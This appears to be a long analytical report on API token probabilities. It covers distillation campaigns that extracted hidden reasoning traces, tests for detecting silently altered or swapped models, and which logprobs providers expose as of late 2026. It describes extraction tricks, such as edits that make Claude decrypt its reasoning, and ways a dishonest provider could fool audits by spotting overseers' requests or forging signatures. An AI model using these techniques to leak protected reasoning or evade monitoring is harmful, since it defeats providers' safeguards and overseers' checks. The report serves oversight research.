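OpenAI's two accounts from late 2026 concern reasoning traces, which it hides from users. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an operation that made OpenAI's models reproduce hidden reasoning in readable form. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI saw the first activity on 1 July, counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and had identified 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when it says it stopped the operation. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw that the operation used.

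OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but was unsure whether all of the activity was connected. Johnson points out that OpenAI offered no technical evidence for the attribution. The company told him it was withholding further information for security reasons. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment, but his article includes no reply.

A second account, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, followed on 20 November. It describes a test in which OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security work, which O'Shei (2026) summarizes in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. Students that learned from exact reasoning traces outperformed those that learned from summaries, even after some reinforcement learning. OpenAI also measured how often attackers could extract hidden reasoning from its models.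 Their success rate fell from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. The attackers were six AI models, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a report in Chinese. It adds that OpenAI bans thousands of linked accounts in a typical week and sometimes tens of thousands.

Anthropic has taken a similar course. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. Anthropic fears that copies without strong safeguards could cause harm, for example through biological weapons or cyberattacks, and it accuses Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, of distilling the cyber abilities of leading US models.

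Hiding the exact reasoning traces may protect a model less than OpenAI's test suggests. Providers usually show users a summary of the reasoning, and Javaheri and colleagues had a weak model expand these summaries into approximate traces. They first tested this with an open 14-billion-parameter teacher, whose real traces they could see, and a 3-billion-parameter student. After reinforcement learning, the student gained about as much from the approximate traces as from the real ones. They then applied the method to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6, and concluded that summaries do not prevent copying. This doesn't directly conflict with OpenAI's finding, because OpenAI's students learned from unexpanded summaries and worked on security tasks instead of mathematics.

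Reasoning traces are so useful for copying a model because they contain the steps that lead to an answer. If a teacher model generates 5,000 tokens of reasoning and then answers "42", a student model that sees only the answer has one useful token to learn from. The probabilities for that token would show which other answers were likely, but not how to work out any of them. After a long trace, the teacher also usually gives its answer a probability close to 100%, so the probabilities add almost nothing to the text. For a reasoning model with a hidden trace, logprobs for the final answer are therefore probably much less useful for copying it than the trace would be.

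Hiding traces also makes overseers' work harder. O'Shei objects that users pay for these tokens and need them to notice when an automated process is going wrong. Several methods for catching errors in reasoning models also depend on a visible trace. If a provider hides answer logprobs for the same reason it hides traces, overseers lose both, although there is much stronger evidence that copiers want the traces than that they want the logprobs.

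### How far the campaigns settle the question

Withholding token probabilities does not prevent large-scale copying, because a provider that sells text to the public already supplies the main material for it. If Anthropic's account is right, three companies maintained thousands of false accounts to collect text from 16 million exchanges with a model that did not return token probabilities.

Releasing probabilities could still add risk. The companies accused of distilling Claude could not have used its probabilities, so we can't tell from their behaviour whether they would have wanted them. Alibaba's developers used probabilities when they distilled their own models, which suggests that someone copying another company's model would also use them if they had access.

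Logprobs may add risk mostly by letting a distiller copy a model with fewer queries. If each exchange with logprobs were worth 1.2 exchanges without them, the 16 million exchanges could shrink to about 13 million, which would make little difference to a company that can run campaigns of this size. If each were worth ten, 1.6 million would be enough. That smaller campaign would cost less, and it would be easier to hide because Anthropic looks for huge volumes of similar prompts spread over coordinated accounts. But a provider can see which accounts request logprobs, so a distiller who requested them on every reply would give it another pattern to look for.

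The risk also depends on the kind of access. A bank that receives the chosen token's logprob for one-word classifications gets little that would help train a student model. Someone who can submit millions of passages and receive the full list of logprobs at every position gets close to what developers use in their own distillation. Evidence about the risk of such broad access is a poor reason to refuse access as limited as the bank's.

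### Measuring the added risk

An experiment could estimate how many text-only examples one example with probabilities replaces. Researchers would train identical students on one strong teacher's replies to the same set of prompts. One student would get only the text, and the others would also get the chosen token's logprob, the top 5 logprobs, the top 20 or the full list. Researchers would then train the text-only student on more replies until it matched each of the others. A separate group of students would get the teacher's probabilities for text they generated themselves, as in Alibaba's method.

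Several design choices would determine whether the result applied to real copying. The researchers should compare student models with each other both before and after reinforcement learning, since Javaheri and colleagues found that early differences can disappear. At least some students should use a different vocabulary from the teacher's, as a rival's model normally would. The tests should cover the abilities that the reported campaigns targeted, such as coding with tools, because better prediction of ordinary text may not improve them. Repeating the experiment with larger teachers and students would show whether the gain grows or shrinks with scale.

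Outside researchers could do much of this work without a provider's help. Anyone with enough computing power can run a model with downloadable weights, such as Kimi K3, and read its full token probabilities. The results might not fully apply to closed models, because their training may differ and their reasoning may be hidden.

Only providers have data on how often copiers request token probabilities. OpenAI and Google have offered logprobs on some of their models, so they should be able to compare how often accounts banned for distillation and ordinary customers using the same models requested them. A much higher rate among the banned accounts would be the first direct sign that copiers value logprobs. A low rate would be weaker evidence that they don't, since a distiller might avoid logprobs for fear of standing out.

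## Can token probabilities show whether a provider is serving the promised model?

An audit applies only to the version of the model that the auditor tested. The provider can later retrain or compress the model, or change its hidden instructions, and customers may notice only that the text is slightly different. Token probabilities offer a cheap and very sensitive way to detect such changes. But the best text-only test now nearly matches them, and neither kind of test can prove which model a provider determined to cheat is running.

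### Why a served model might differ from the promised one

Many changes to a model are routine, such as retraining it to resist a new jailbreak or moving it to different hardware. Others save money, such as quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits. The model can then run on fewer chips and is often only slightly worse. A reseller can also charge for a large model while sending requests to a small one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports that some unofficial resellers make deceptive claims of this kind.

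Some changes are accidents or sabotage. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents in 2025 in which the version of Grok on the social network X ran with altered hidden instructions. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third. The paper also points out that a regulator who assesses a model once assumes the API will keep serving it.

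An overseer needs only a record of last week's outputs to check whether a model has changed since then. Checking that it is the advertised model requires a trusted copy for comparison. The overseer can run that copy if the weights are downloadable, or use the developer's own API to check a reseller of a closed model. But when a developer serves its own closed model, outsiders have no independent copy, so they can only look for changes.

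### Comparing text with a trusted copy

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced the standard text-only test. The overseer sends the same prompts to the API and to the trusted copy, then counts how often two replies have the same token in the same position. If replies from the same source match more often than replies from different sources, the two models probably differ. With 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, the test detected a median of 77.4% of quantized or watermarked versions, at a false alarm rate of 5%. It detected every swap between unrelated models, but only about 75% of swaps within the Llama family.

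Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (an endpoint is one model served by one company) for four Llama models in summer 2024. They flagged 11, and each audit cost less than $1. Some of the 11 were further from Meta's published weights than a different model would have been. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed.

Swaps between different models have become very cheap to detect. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a model repeatedly picks from a short list, such as numbers, letters or colours. Models pick some options more often than others, so 50 answers to each of five prompts give a recognizable pattern. The researchers tested 16 recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. For the four models they analysed in detail, an audit cost between $0.003 and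 $0.048 and gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time. But that figure averages results from 15 substitutes and only one honest endpoint for each model, so the false alarm rate could be as high as 8%. The substitutes were also entirely different models, not compressed versions of the promised one.

Compression and partial substitution are harder to detect. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish text by quantized (compressed) models from text by the originals, but the classifiers did no better than guessing. Benchmark scores were little help either, since Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on one broad knowledge test and its quantized version scored 77.8%. When a quantized model wrote only 20% of the replies, Gao and colleagues' test flagged the provider about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag an honest provider.

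Real faults can also affect only some requests. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's replies. The bugs went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

Token probabilities can improve these comparisons even if the company under audit returns none. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) uses the top 20 logprobs from a developer's official API as the reference. It uses only text from the other companies that serve the model, because they control any logprobs they return. *API-TAIL* (2026) takes one reply to each prompt and calculates how likely the claimed model was to write it. A developer that exposes logprobs therefore helps outsiders check its resellers.

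### Tracking logprobs over time

Logprobs reveal small shifts that are hard to see in text. Suppose an update lowers the probability of "Canberra" from 67% to 65%. An overseer who counts answers needs about 4,400 replies from each version to distinguish that difference from chance. An overseer with logprobs sees the token's logprob change by 0.03 after one query, which is enough to detect the shift if the logprob normally varies by much less.

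The method in Chauvin and colleagues' 2025 paper sends the letter "x", requests one token in reply and records the logprobs of the most likely tokens. One test compares ten requests with ten earlier ones. It averages each token's logprob within each group, then measures the difference between the two sets of averages. To estimate how often chance would produce a difference that large, it shuffles the 20 results between the groups many times and recalculates.

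They tried the logprob test on 290 versions of five open models with up to 8 billion parameters, altered by fine-tuning, deleting weights or adding random noise. The test had an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for repeatedly asking 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for Gao and colleagues' test. The statistical ranges for the first two overlap, so the logprob test's clearer advantages over the algebra questions are that it costs less and detects very small changes. It reliably detected the deletion of 0.1% of a model's weights, while Gao and colleagues' test needed a deletion of about half.

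The researchers then monitored 189 real endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with downloadable weights, where users might expect the most stability. They found none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. None of the 37 has a confirmed cause. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

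### A text-only test that nearly matches logprobs

The same research group later found a way to get similar sensitivity from text. Suppose a model gives "red" and "blue" exactly the same probability, higher than that of any other token, and the overseer sets the API to always pick the most likely token. Tiny rounding differences between runs then decide which word appears, so the overseer sees both across repeated requests. Even a slight change to the weights usually makes one word more likely, and the other stops appearing.

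Chauvin and colleagues' 2026 paper tests this with five such prompts and three replies to each. On a similar set of altered models, the method's AUROC was 0.90, close to that of logprob tracking. At the same price, the next-best text-only method reached 0.61. The table compares the cost of one check by each method, excluding the earlier collection of reference data.

| Test | Needs logprobs? | Requests per check | Result | Cost per check |
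|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | No | About 250 | Caught a median of 77.4% of quantized or watermarked models | Under $1 |
| Miao and colleagues | No | 250 | Over 99.5% correct on whole-model swaps | $0.003 to $0.048 |
| Chauvin and colleagues (2026) | No | 15 | AUROC of 0.90 on small changes | About $0.0003 |
| Chauvin and colleagues (2025) | Yes | 10 | AUROC of 0.915 on small changes | About $0.0002 |

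The first two tests compare an API with a trusted copy of the model, while the last two compare it with its own earlier outputs. The tests were also evaluated on different kinds of change, so their accuracy figures are not directly comparable.

A full logprob test every hour would cost about $1.40 a year, compared with $2.20 for the new text-only method, a saving too small to matter to most overseers. The published yearly price for hourly logprob monitoring is only $0.14, but that pays for one request an hour, and the test needs ten.

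The text-only method also works on more endpoints. The researchers found suitable prompts for 78% of 131 inexpensive endpoints, whereas only 23% of the endpoints they reached through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned logprobs. The text-only method failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the overseer couldn't see the first token. Over 23 days of monitoring 53 endpoints, the method detected eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed that in one of these, Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion.

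### False alarms

Logprobs vary even when the model hasn't changed. A server processes many customers' requests together, and the mix affects how it rounds its calculations. Successive requests may also go to different chips. Cai and colleagues found that one model's logprobs differed between two kinds of Nvidia chip and between two software packages. An overseer therefore has to learn an endpoint's normal variation before treating a shift in logprobs as evidence that the model has changed.

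Frequent testing makes this worse, because a test with a 5% false alarm rate, run every hour, would raise about 440 false alarms a year. In their live monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only when their measure rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. That should remove nearly all false alarms, but the laboratory results don't show how many small changes such a strict rule would miss.

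Overseers may also disagree about what counts as a false alarm. *AgentProv* (2026) applied three tests to the same nine endpoints on OpenRouter. Seven passed its own test, which is based on how a model chooses tools, while one passed Gao and colleagues' test and two passed a third. The stricter tests may have detected hidden prompts that providers had added, but nobody outside those companies knows what they were running. A customer who only wants the right model might ignore an added prompt, but an auditor who has certified the model's behaviour would want to know about it.

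### Working out what changed

An alarm from logprob tracking could mean a new model, a new hidden prompt or new chips. Chauvin and colleagues argue that any systematic change can affect users and that providers should disclose it. They see their test as a cheap first check that an overseer can use to decide when to investigate further.

Full probabilities can narrow down the cause. A model's outputs all lie in a small space that its last layer determines, and Finlayson and colleagues used this to estimate the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5-turbo. In February 2024, they collected nearly 6,000 full outputs, which varied in at most 4,600 to 4,650 independent directions. They treat this as an upper limit, because faulty outputs can only add directions. Their best guess is 4,096, since developers usually choose powers of two, with 4,608 as the alternative. A hidden dimension of 4,096 would suggest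 about 7 billion parameters, unless the model was a mixture of experts. They put the cost at under $1,000, although their price table lists $2,724 for the version of the method they used.

They argue that customers could use the same information to detect unannounced updates. Changing only the hidden prompt changes the outputs but not the space, while retraining the whole model changes both.

| What the overseer sees | Likely explanation |
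|---|---|
| Same outputs, same space | No update |
| Different outputs, same space | A new hidden prompt, or retraining that left the last layer alone |
| A limited change in the space | Light fine-tuning with a method called LoRA (the researchers only speculate that this is detectable) |
| A different space | Full fine-tuning |

The space that a model's outputs occupy is specific enough to identify the model from one full set of token probabilities. An output from one saved training stage of Pythia-70M, a small open model, fitted that stage but not the ones saved just before and after it. An auditor could use this to catch a company selling someone else's model as its own. But the company could escape the test with a little extra fine-tuning, so a mismatch wouldn't prove that the model is its own.

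Finlayson and colleagues conclude that the benefits to customers outweigh any known harm to providers. They think the worst consequence is that copying methods that rely on full outputs become about 25 times cheaper. A provider might reasonably worry more about that now than in 2024, given the distillation campaigns reported since. The argument is also less practical now, because Google and OpenAI have restricted the access that made full outputs cheap to collect.

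A shorter list of probabilities can reveal a change in the number format of a model's logits. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, ICLR 2026) shows that 20 logprobs from a single request are enough to identify the format. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, any number between 16 and 32 must be a multiple of 0.125. Converting logits to logprobs subtracts the same amount from each, so logits of 20.125, 19.5 and 18.25 might come back as logprobs of −0.524, −1.149 and −2.399. Adding 20.649 to each gives multiples of 0.125 again. If the logits were in a finer format, a single shift would be very unlikely to turn a long list of logprobs into multiples of 0.125.

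The method can reliably tell apart four number formats, one 32-bit, two 16-bit and one 8-bit. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 used 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16, a 16-bit format. Providers had not meant to reveal this, but it is far less sensitive than a layer of weights. If a model's logits switched from 32-bit to 16-bit, an overseer would know that the provider had changed how it runs the model. An unchanged format would not rule out a change, because the provider could compress the weights and still compute the logits in the original format.

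### Signatures and dishonest providers

A dishonest provider can try to recognize an overseer's requests and send only those to the promised model. Cai and colleagues warn that it could also return correct logprobs for those requests alone. An hourly request containing only the letter "x" would be easy to spot. Text-only tests with fixed prompts have the same weakness. Using prompts that look like ordinary requests partly protects both kinds of test.

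A provider could also make up the probabilities. An overseer can catch crude fakes by repeating a prompt, because a token with a reported probability of 67% should appear in about 67 of 100 replies. A match doesn't show that the replies or the probabilities come from the promised model.

In 2025, Finlayson and colleagues proposed a stronger check. A model's full outputs lie on an ellipse, which can serve as its signature. They compared outputs from four open models and found that each output was closer to its own model's ellipse than to the others by several orders of magnitude. Outsiders who extract a model's space can fake it, but the cost of working out a large model's ellipse makes this signature much harder to forge. They suggest that the law could require providers to give their ellipses to a trusted third party. If a user sued over a harmful reply and the provider denied writing it,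 the third party could check the reply's logprobs against the ellipse.

The signature protects the provider and the third party against forgery by outsiders better than it protects customers against the provider. Anyone who has a model's last layer can generate points on its ellipse without running the rest of the model, so a provider could attach valid signatures to a cheaper model's text. The researchers acknowledge that someone could also splice together genuine outputs from different replies. The check also requires the full list of probabilities, and any change to the last layer, even an innocent one, changes the signature. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) proves a stronger result for a signature that uses the order of the tokens, but it is still an open question for both kinds of signature whether someone could fake individual outputs.

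Passing a test is therefore weak evidence that a provider isn't deliberately cheating. *Real Money, Fake Models* warns that a pass on Gao and colleagues' test does not certify that a provider is serving the promised model, because it covers only the samples tested. Cai and colleagues consider logprobs the strongest software check but not accurate enough, and they favour secure hardware that can attest to which model it is running.

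## What do providers expose now, and how has that changed?

At the end of 2026, closed providers expose fewer token probabilities than they did a year or two earlier. Anthropic has never returned them. Google stopped returning them with its Gemini 3 models, and OpenAI returns them only for some models, usually only if the customer turns reasoning off. None of the three has publicly explained these limits. An overseer who wants every probability has to use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

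| Provider and models | Probabilities per token, late 2026 | Conditions | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None | Reasoning is always on | None |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | Apparently some, number not stated | Reasoning off | None |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Not stated | Not stated | None |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 | 1 to 20 in tests from early 2026 | Reasoning off | None |
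| OpenAI: GPT-4.1 | Up to 20 in tests up to January 2026 | None known | Not applicable |
| Google: Gemini 2.5 | Up to 20 | Most reliable through Vertex AI | Not applicable |
| Google: Gemini 3 series | None | Not applicable | None |
| Anthropic: all Claude models | None | Not applicable | None |
| xAI: Grok | Some in 2025, now unclear | Unclear | None |
| Amazon Bedrock: OpenAI and Claude models | Not stated | Features vary by region | None |
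| Open-weight models on the user's own hardware | All | Enough computing power | Not applicable |

### OpenAI

OpenAI's early completion models, such as Ada, Babbage and Davinci, continued a customer's text and could return logprobs with their output. The chat models that replaced them in 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, at first returned only text. OpenAI added logprobs to its chat models late that year, for up to five tokens per position and later for up to 20. At the end of December 2023, however, a developer moving fine-tuned completion models to GPT-3.5 Turbo still got an error when requesting logprobs, days before the old models were due to shut down. In March 2024, OpenAI restricted requests that combine logprobs with logit bias, because researchers had used the combination to recover a model's last layer.

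A bigger change came with reasoning models, none of which had returned logprobs since o1-preview, released in September 2024, as a user points out in the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* The developer who started the thread had used logprobs to judge confidence in answers based on retrieved documents, and lost that signal when moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini.

OpenAI's newer interface, the Responses API, also lacked logprobs when it launched in March 2025. In the thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, one user doubted that OpenAI would ever add them, partly because logprobs allow "revelations undesirable to OpenAI". OpenAI later added them, and another user confirmed that requesting 20 per token worked with GPT-4.1 nano.

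From GPT-5.1 onward, OpenAI's GPT-5 models appear to return logprobs only when reasoning is turned off. In early 2026, users of OpenAI's forum obtained logprobs from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, and those who posted their code had turned reasoning off. The original GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably returned no logprobs because it always did at least minimal reasoning. The setting that turns reasoning off was added with GPT-5.1 that November. According to O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model* (2026), an essay for developers, OpenAI no longer provides any logprobs for the GPT-5 models. This is right about the original GPT-5 and about later models when they reason, but wrong about later models with reasoning off. Reasoning does not explain the case of gpt-5-chat, which did not reason and still returned no logprobs, according to the user who dated the change to o1-preview.

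Even with reasoning off, access was unreliable. A user's table in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* shows that GPT-5.1 returned up to five candidates per token. The other three models in the table returned the chosen token's logprob, but requests for two or more candidates failed. According to a later post, GPT-5.4 had begun to return 20 candidates per token, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. Pawar and colleagues also received only the chosen token's logprob from GPT-5.4 when they tested hallucination detectors.

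These failures look more like bugs than policy. They produced a generic server error, whereas requests that OpenAI means to refuse get a specific message, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." A developer also reported in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that both models returned an empty list when a request for logprobs also fixed the format of the reply. GPT-4.1 returned logprobs under the same conditions. This gap affects classification, where logprobs are especially useful and software often fixes the reply format.

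OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists the absence of logprobs among the changes that came with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove logprob requests unless they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra have that setting, which implies that they still return logprobs. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have the setting. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6.2 on 17 November doesn't mention logprobs.

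A company that sorts customer messages with GPT-6 Luna can therefore probably still get a confidence score, but an auditor of GPT-6 Astra cannot. The remaining logprobs also cover only the model's own reply, so evaluators can't use these settings to get the probability of text they supply, which some need for multiple-choice tests or estimates of rare behaviour.

### Google

Google's record is less consistent. In the thread *Get logprobs at output token level*, one developer describes reaching a daily limit on logprob requests after three calls, and others got errors from Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 models. But Zhang and colleagues obtained 20 logprobs per token from a Gemini 2.0 model for their study of number formats, so access seems to have depended on when and how a customer requested it.

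Google officially introduced logprobs on Vertex AI, its cloud platform for developers, on 16 July 2025. Dong announced that "the model's reasoning is no longer a black box." Access still depended on which API a developer used. In *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, one user reported getting logprobs from Gemini 2.5 Pro through Vertex AI. Another had spent almost a year trying to use them for several projects, and said access had moved between Vertex AI and the ordinary Gemini API, worked on both for a few months, and then stopped. Google's newer Interactions API has no logprob settings, according to a developer in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API*.

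The Gemini 3 models briefly returned logprobs too. A developer writes in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests for five logprobs per token worked on preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro until the API began rejecting them. Later in 2026, J_Kvt asked Google in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* whether this was a bug or a decision, and whether the feature would return. The reply on Google's forum was that the API was working as intended and that logprobs "are no longer returned for 3.X models". It gave no reason and didn't say whether they would return. J_Kvt could still get logprobs from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The reply doesn't cover Gemini 4, Google's newest model.

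### Anthropic

Anthropic's policy on logprobs has not changed. Its interface for requests written for OpenAI's software ignores any request for logprobs and always leaves the field empty, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*. An older version of the page, from the time of Claude Opus 4, also lists logprobs as ignored.

Customers' control over how Claude picks its tokens has changed. An API typically offers three settings for this. Temperature divides every logit before softmax turns them into probabilities, so a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities alone and a lower one makes the most likely token even more likely. In the toy model from the first section, a temperature of 0.5 raises Canberra from 67% to 87% and cuts Melbourne from 9% to under 2%. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks Canberra. The second setting, top_p, limits the choice to the most likely tokens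 that together reach a given probability. A top_p of 0.9 would rule out Melbourne, because the other two cities add up to 91%. The third, top_k, limits the choice to a fixed number of the most likely tokens.

Anthropic removed these controls in stages. Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, rejected any value other than the default. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 did the same in May and Claude Sonnet 5 in June. Anthropic's *API versions* describes the last step, an API version dated 21 October that returns an error on every model if a request contains any of the three settings. EconoTimes' *Anthropic API Version Rejects Requests With Three Sampling Fields* (2026) adds that this applies even to default values, and that requests now run at a temperature of 1.

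Customers can still choose the previous version of the API, but this restores the controls only on models older than Claude Opus 4.7, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic is gradually retiring its older models. For example, it set 30 November as the retirement date for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### What fixed settings do to repeated sampling

An overseer without logprobs can still ask the same question several times and compare the answers. For hallucination checks, a fixed temperature of 1 does little harm and may help. Ten samples from the toy model at 1 would include about three wrong cities, revealing its uncertainty, whereas at 0 all ten would be Canberra. Sampling at 1 also measures how often the model gives an answer under the settings customers now have to use.

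The customer's live answer becomes less predictable. A company that used to set the temperature to 0 would always have got "Canberra" from the toy model, but would now get a different city a third of the time. It could ask several times and use the most common reply, but it would have to pay for each one.

Tests for silent model changes lose much more. The best text-only method, from Chauvin and colleagues, depends on one of two equally likely words disappearing after an update, which happens only if the API always picks the most likely token. At a temperature of 1, both words keep appearing, and an overseer would need roughly 19,000 replies from each version to tell a shift in one word's frequency from 50% to 51% apart from chance. The method therefore no longer works as designed on recent Claude models. GPT-6 Astra also rejects custom temperatures, so overseers of that model have lost both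 logprobs and their best text-only substitute. Eshra and colleagues' method for estimating extreme behaviour also used each model's most likely reply. It could still run on Claude Sonnet 4.6 through the older API version, but it would have to be changed to run on Claude's current models.

Resellers can ignore unsupported settings instead of returning an error, as OpenRouter does with the three settings on Claude Opus 4.7. An overseer who asks for a temperature of 0 through OpenRouter may unknowingly get replies generated at 1, and could mistake ordinary randomness for a change in the model.

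Each sample has also become more expensive on models that always reason. Anthropic charges $20 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, and customers can't turn off the model's reasoning. If a typical reply takes 2,000 tokens including the reasoning, ten extra samples cost 40 cents. Rereading the prompt adds little to the cost because Anthropic can store it between requests. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, reading a stored prompt of 10,000 tokens costs a tenth of a cent instead of two cents.

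### xAI and Amazon Bedrock

xAI returned logprobs for at least some Grok models in 2025, since Chauvin and colleagues used them to monitor its API. Its current policy is harder to establish. A developer who requested three candidates per token from Grok 4.20 through a gateway got an ordinary reply with no logprobs and no warning. The gateway may have dropped them, so this doesn't show what xAI's own API returns.

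Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that hosts other companies' models, doesn't appear to let users get around the developers' restrictions. OpenAI made GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 available there in June 2026 through a version of its Responses API. That version's features vary by region, and OpenAI did not promise that they would include logprobs. Anthropic extended its October API version to Claude 4.7 and later models on Bedrock, while older Claude models there still use the previous version.

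### Stated and inferred reasons

Providers have published rules about token probabilities but almost no reasons for them. OpenAI's error message that reasoning models don't support logprobs restates the restriction but doesn't give a reason for it. Google confirmed in a reply that its restriction is deliberate. Anthropic lists the sampling settings it removed and the logprob requests it ignores, without explaining either.

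Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* does explain a related restriction, which stops customers of some models from editing the earlier part of a conversation while keeping Claude's encrypted reasoning. Distillers had used such edits to make Claude decrypt and print the reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges that customers also have legitimate reasons to edit conversations. It first applied the restriction to accounts created since 31 August, because it sees the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts, and extended it to every account for Claude Fable 5.2. The explanation shows that Anthropic will inconvenience honest customers to protect reasoning traces, but it doesn't mention logprobs.

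Distillation is nevertheless the reason outsiders most often suggest for withholding logprobs. O'Reilly's essay argues that without them a copier learns less from each example and so needs more time. This explanation fits the timing at Google, which withdrew logprobs in the year that US companies and agencies made their main accusations of distillation. It also fits OpenAI, which has withheld logprobs and hidden reasoning traces since its first reasoning model. It explains Anthropic's original choice less well, because Anthropic left logprobs out long before it reported any distillation campaigns. The 2024 extraction attack is a weaker explanation for the recent changes. Google launched logprobs on Vertex AI more than a year after learning of the attack, and both Google and OpenAI had already restricted the combination of settings that made it cheap.

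Providers may also withhold logprobs from reasoning models to keep the reasoning hidden. Logprobs normally come with the tokens they score, so releasing them for hidden reasoning would reveal it. This would justify withholding logprobs for the reasoning but not for the visible answer. A user in the thread about GPT-5 speculates instead that OpenAI dropped logprobs because it was already running a separate calculation to keep them from revealing special tokens. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

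Anthropic's watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in Claude's text that a detector can recognize, is the best clue to why the company restricted the sampling settings. Such watermarks usually work by biasing the random choice between tokens, which is impossible if the software always picks the most likely one. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that text from several older models may not reliably carry the watermark when a customer changes temperature, top_p or top_k. It gives no such warning for newer models, which reject those changes. Anthropic has committed to marking Claude's text under a European Union code of practice, so it has a motive to restrict the settings. But the company has not given this as its reason, and it restricted the settings on Claude Opus 4.7 more than six months before announcing that the model's text carried the watermark.

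### The case for restoring the top 20

O'Reilly's essay argues that much of the unreliability people blame on language models comes from what providers leave out of their APIs. When a model gives two tokens almost equal probability, a developer who sees only the chosen token can't tell that the model nearly gave a different answer. The essay argues that providers should return at least the 20 most likely tokens at every position, including in the reasoning, and that even 20 is too few for some classification tasks. A company sorting documents into 50 categories, for example, would get no score for at least 30 of the categories.

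The essay treats withholding token probabilities as a policy choice, because the model computes them anyway and returning them costs almost nothing. Providers that want to keep their main API simple could offer a separate one for advanced users. OpenAI and Google each already run more than one interface, and OpenAI added another, the Decisions API, in October. The essay also warns that providers may lose developers to open-weight models, and that reliability becomes a safety concern when companies use models in medicine or law.

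Providers could reply that logprobs have improved hallucination detection only modestly in tests, and the essay doesn't measure the improvement it expects. The essay also accepts that providers need to take distillation seriously. The faults in the GPT-5 models suggest that supporting the feature also requires more than computing power.

The essay's request is much harder to grant because it includes the reasoning. Logprobs for every reasoning token would reveal the reasoning trace, which OpenAI and Anthropic have spent 2026 trying to protect. Requesting logprobs only for the visible answer would avoid that conflict. They would help most when the model answers without reasoning first, and OpenAI already allows logprobs in that case on some models. Developers using those models would benefit from clearer documentation, working top-20 lists and support for fixed reply formats.

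### Open-weight models as an alternative

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read the probability of every token, both in the model's replies and in any text they supply. They can also see the full reasoning trace and control the sampling settings. Overseers therefore have all the access they need to monitor the model, estimate how often rare behaviours occur and run standard multiple-choice tests, without anyone's permission.

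Some of these models can be used for oversight. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two models with 20 and 120 billion parameters that classify content as safe or unsafe. A company could run one on the text of a closed model's conversations and read the classifier's full probabilities, even if the closed model returned none.

The main obstacle to running an open-weight model oneself is hardware. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about a terabyte, enough to fill 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Many companies therefore rent open-weight models from a hosting service, where they face some of the same limits as with a closed API. Most of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues reached through OpenRouter returned no logprobs, and hosts that return them decide how many.

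A bank choosing a model for a new service can take this into account and pick an open-weight one if it performs well enough, but an auditor or government tester usually can't choose which model to examine. If they need to find out whether GPT-6 Astra deceives its users, another model's probabilities are a poor substitute for Astra's own.

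## Can less precise probabilities serve monitors and still limit extraction?
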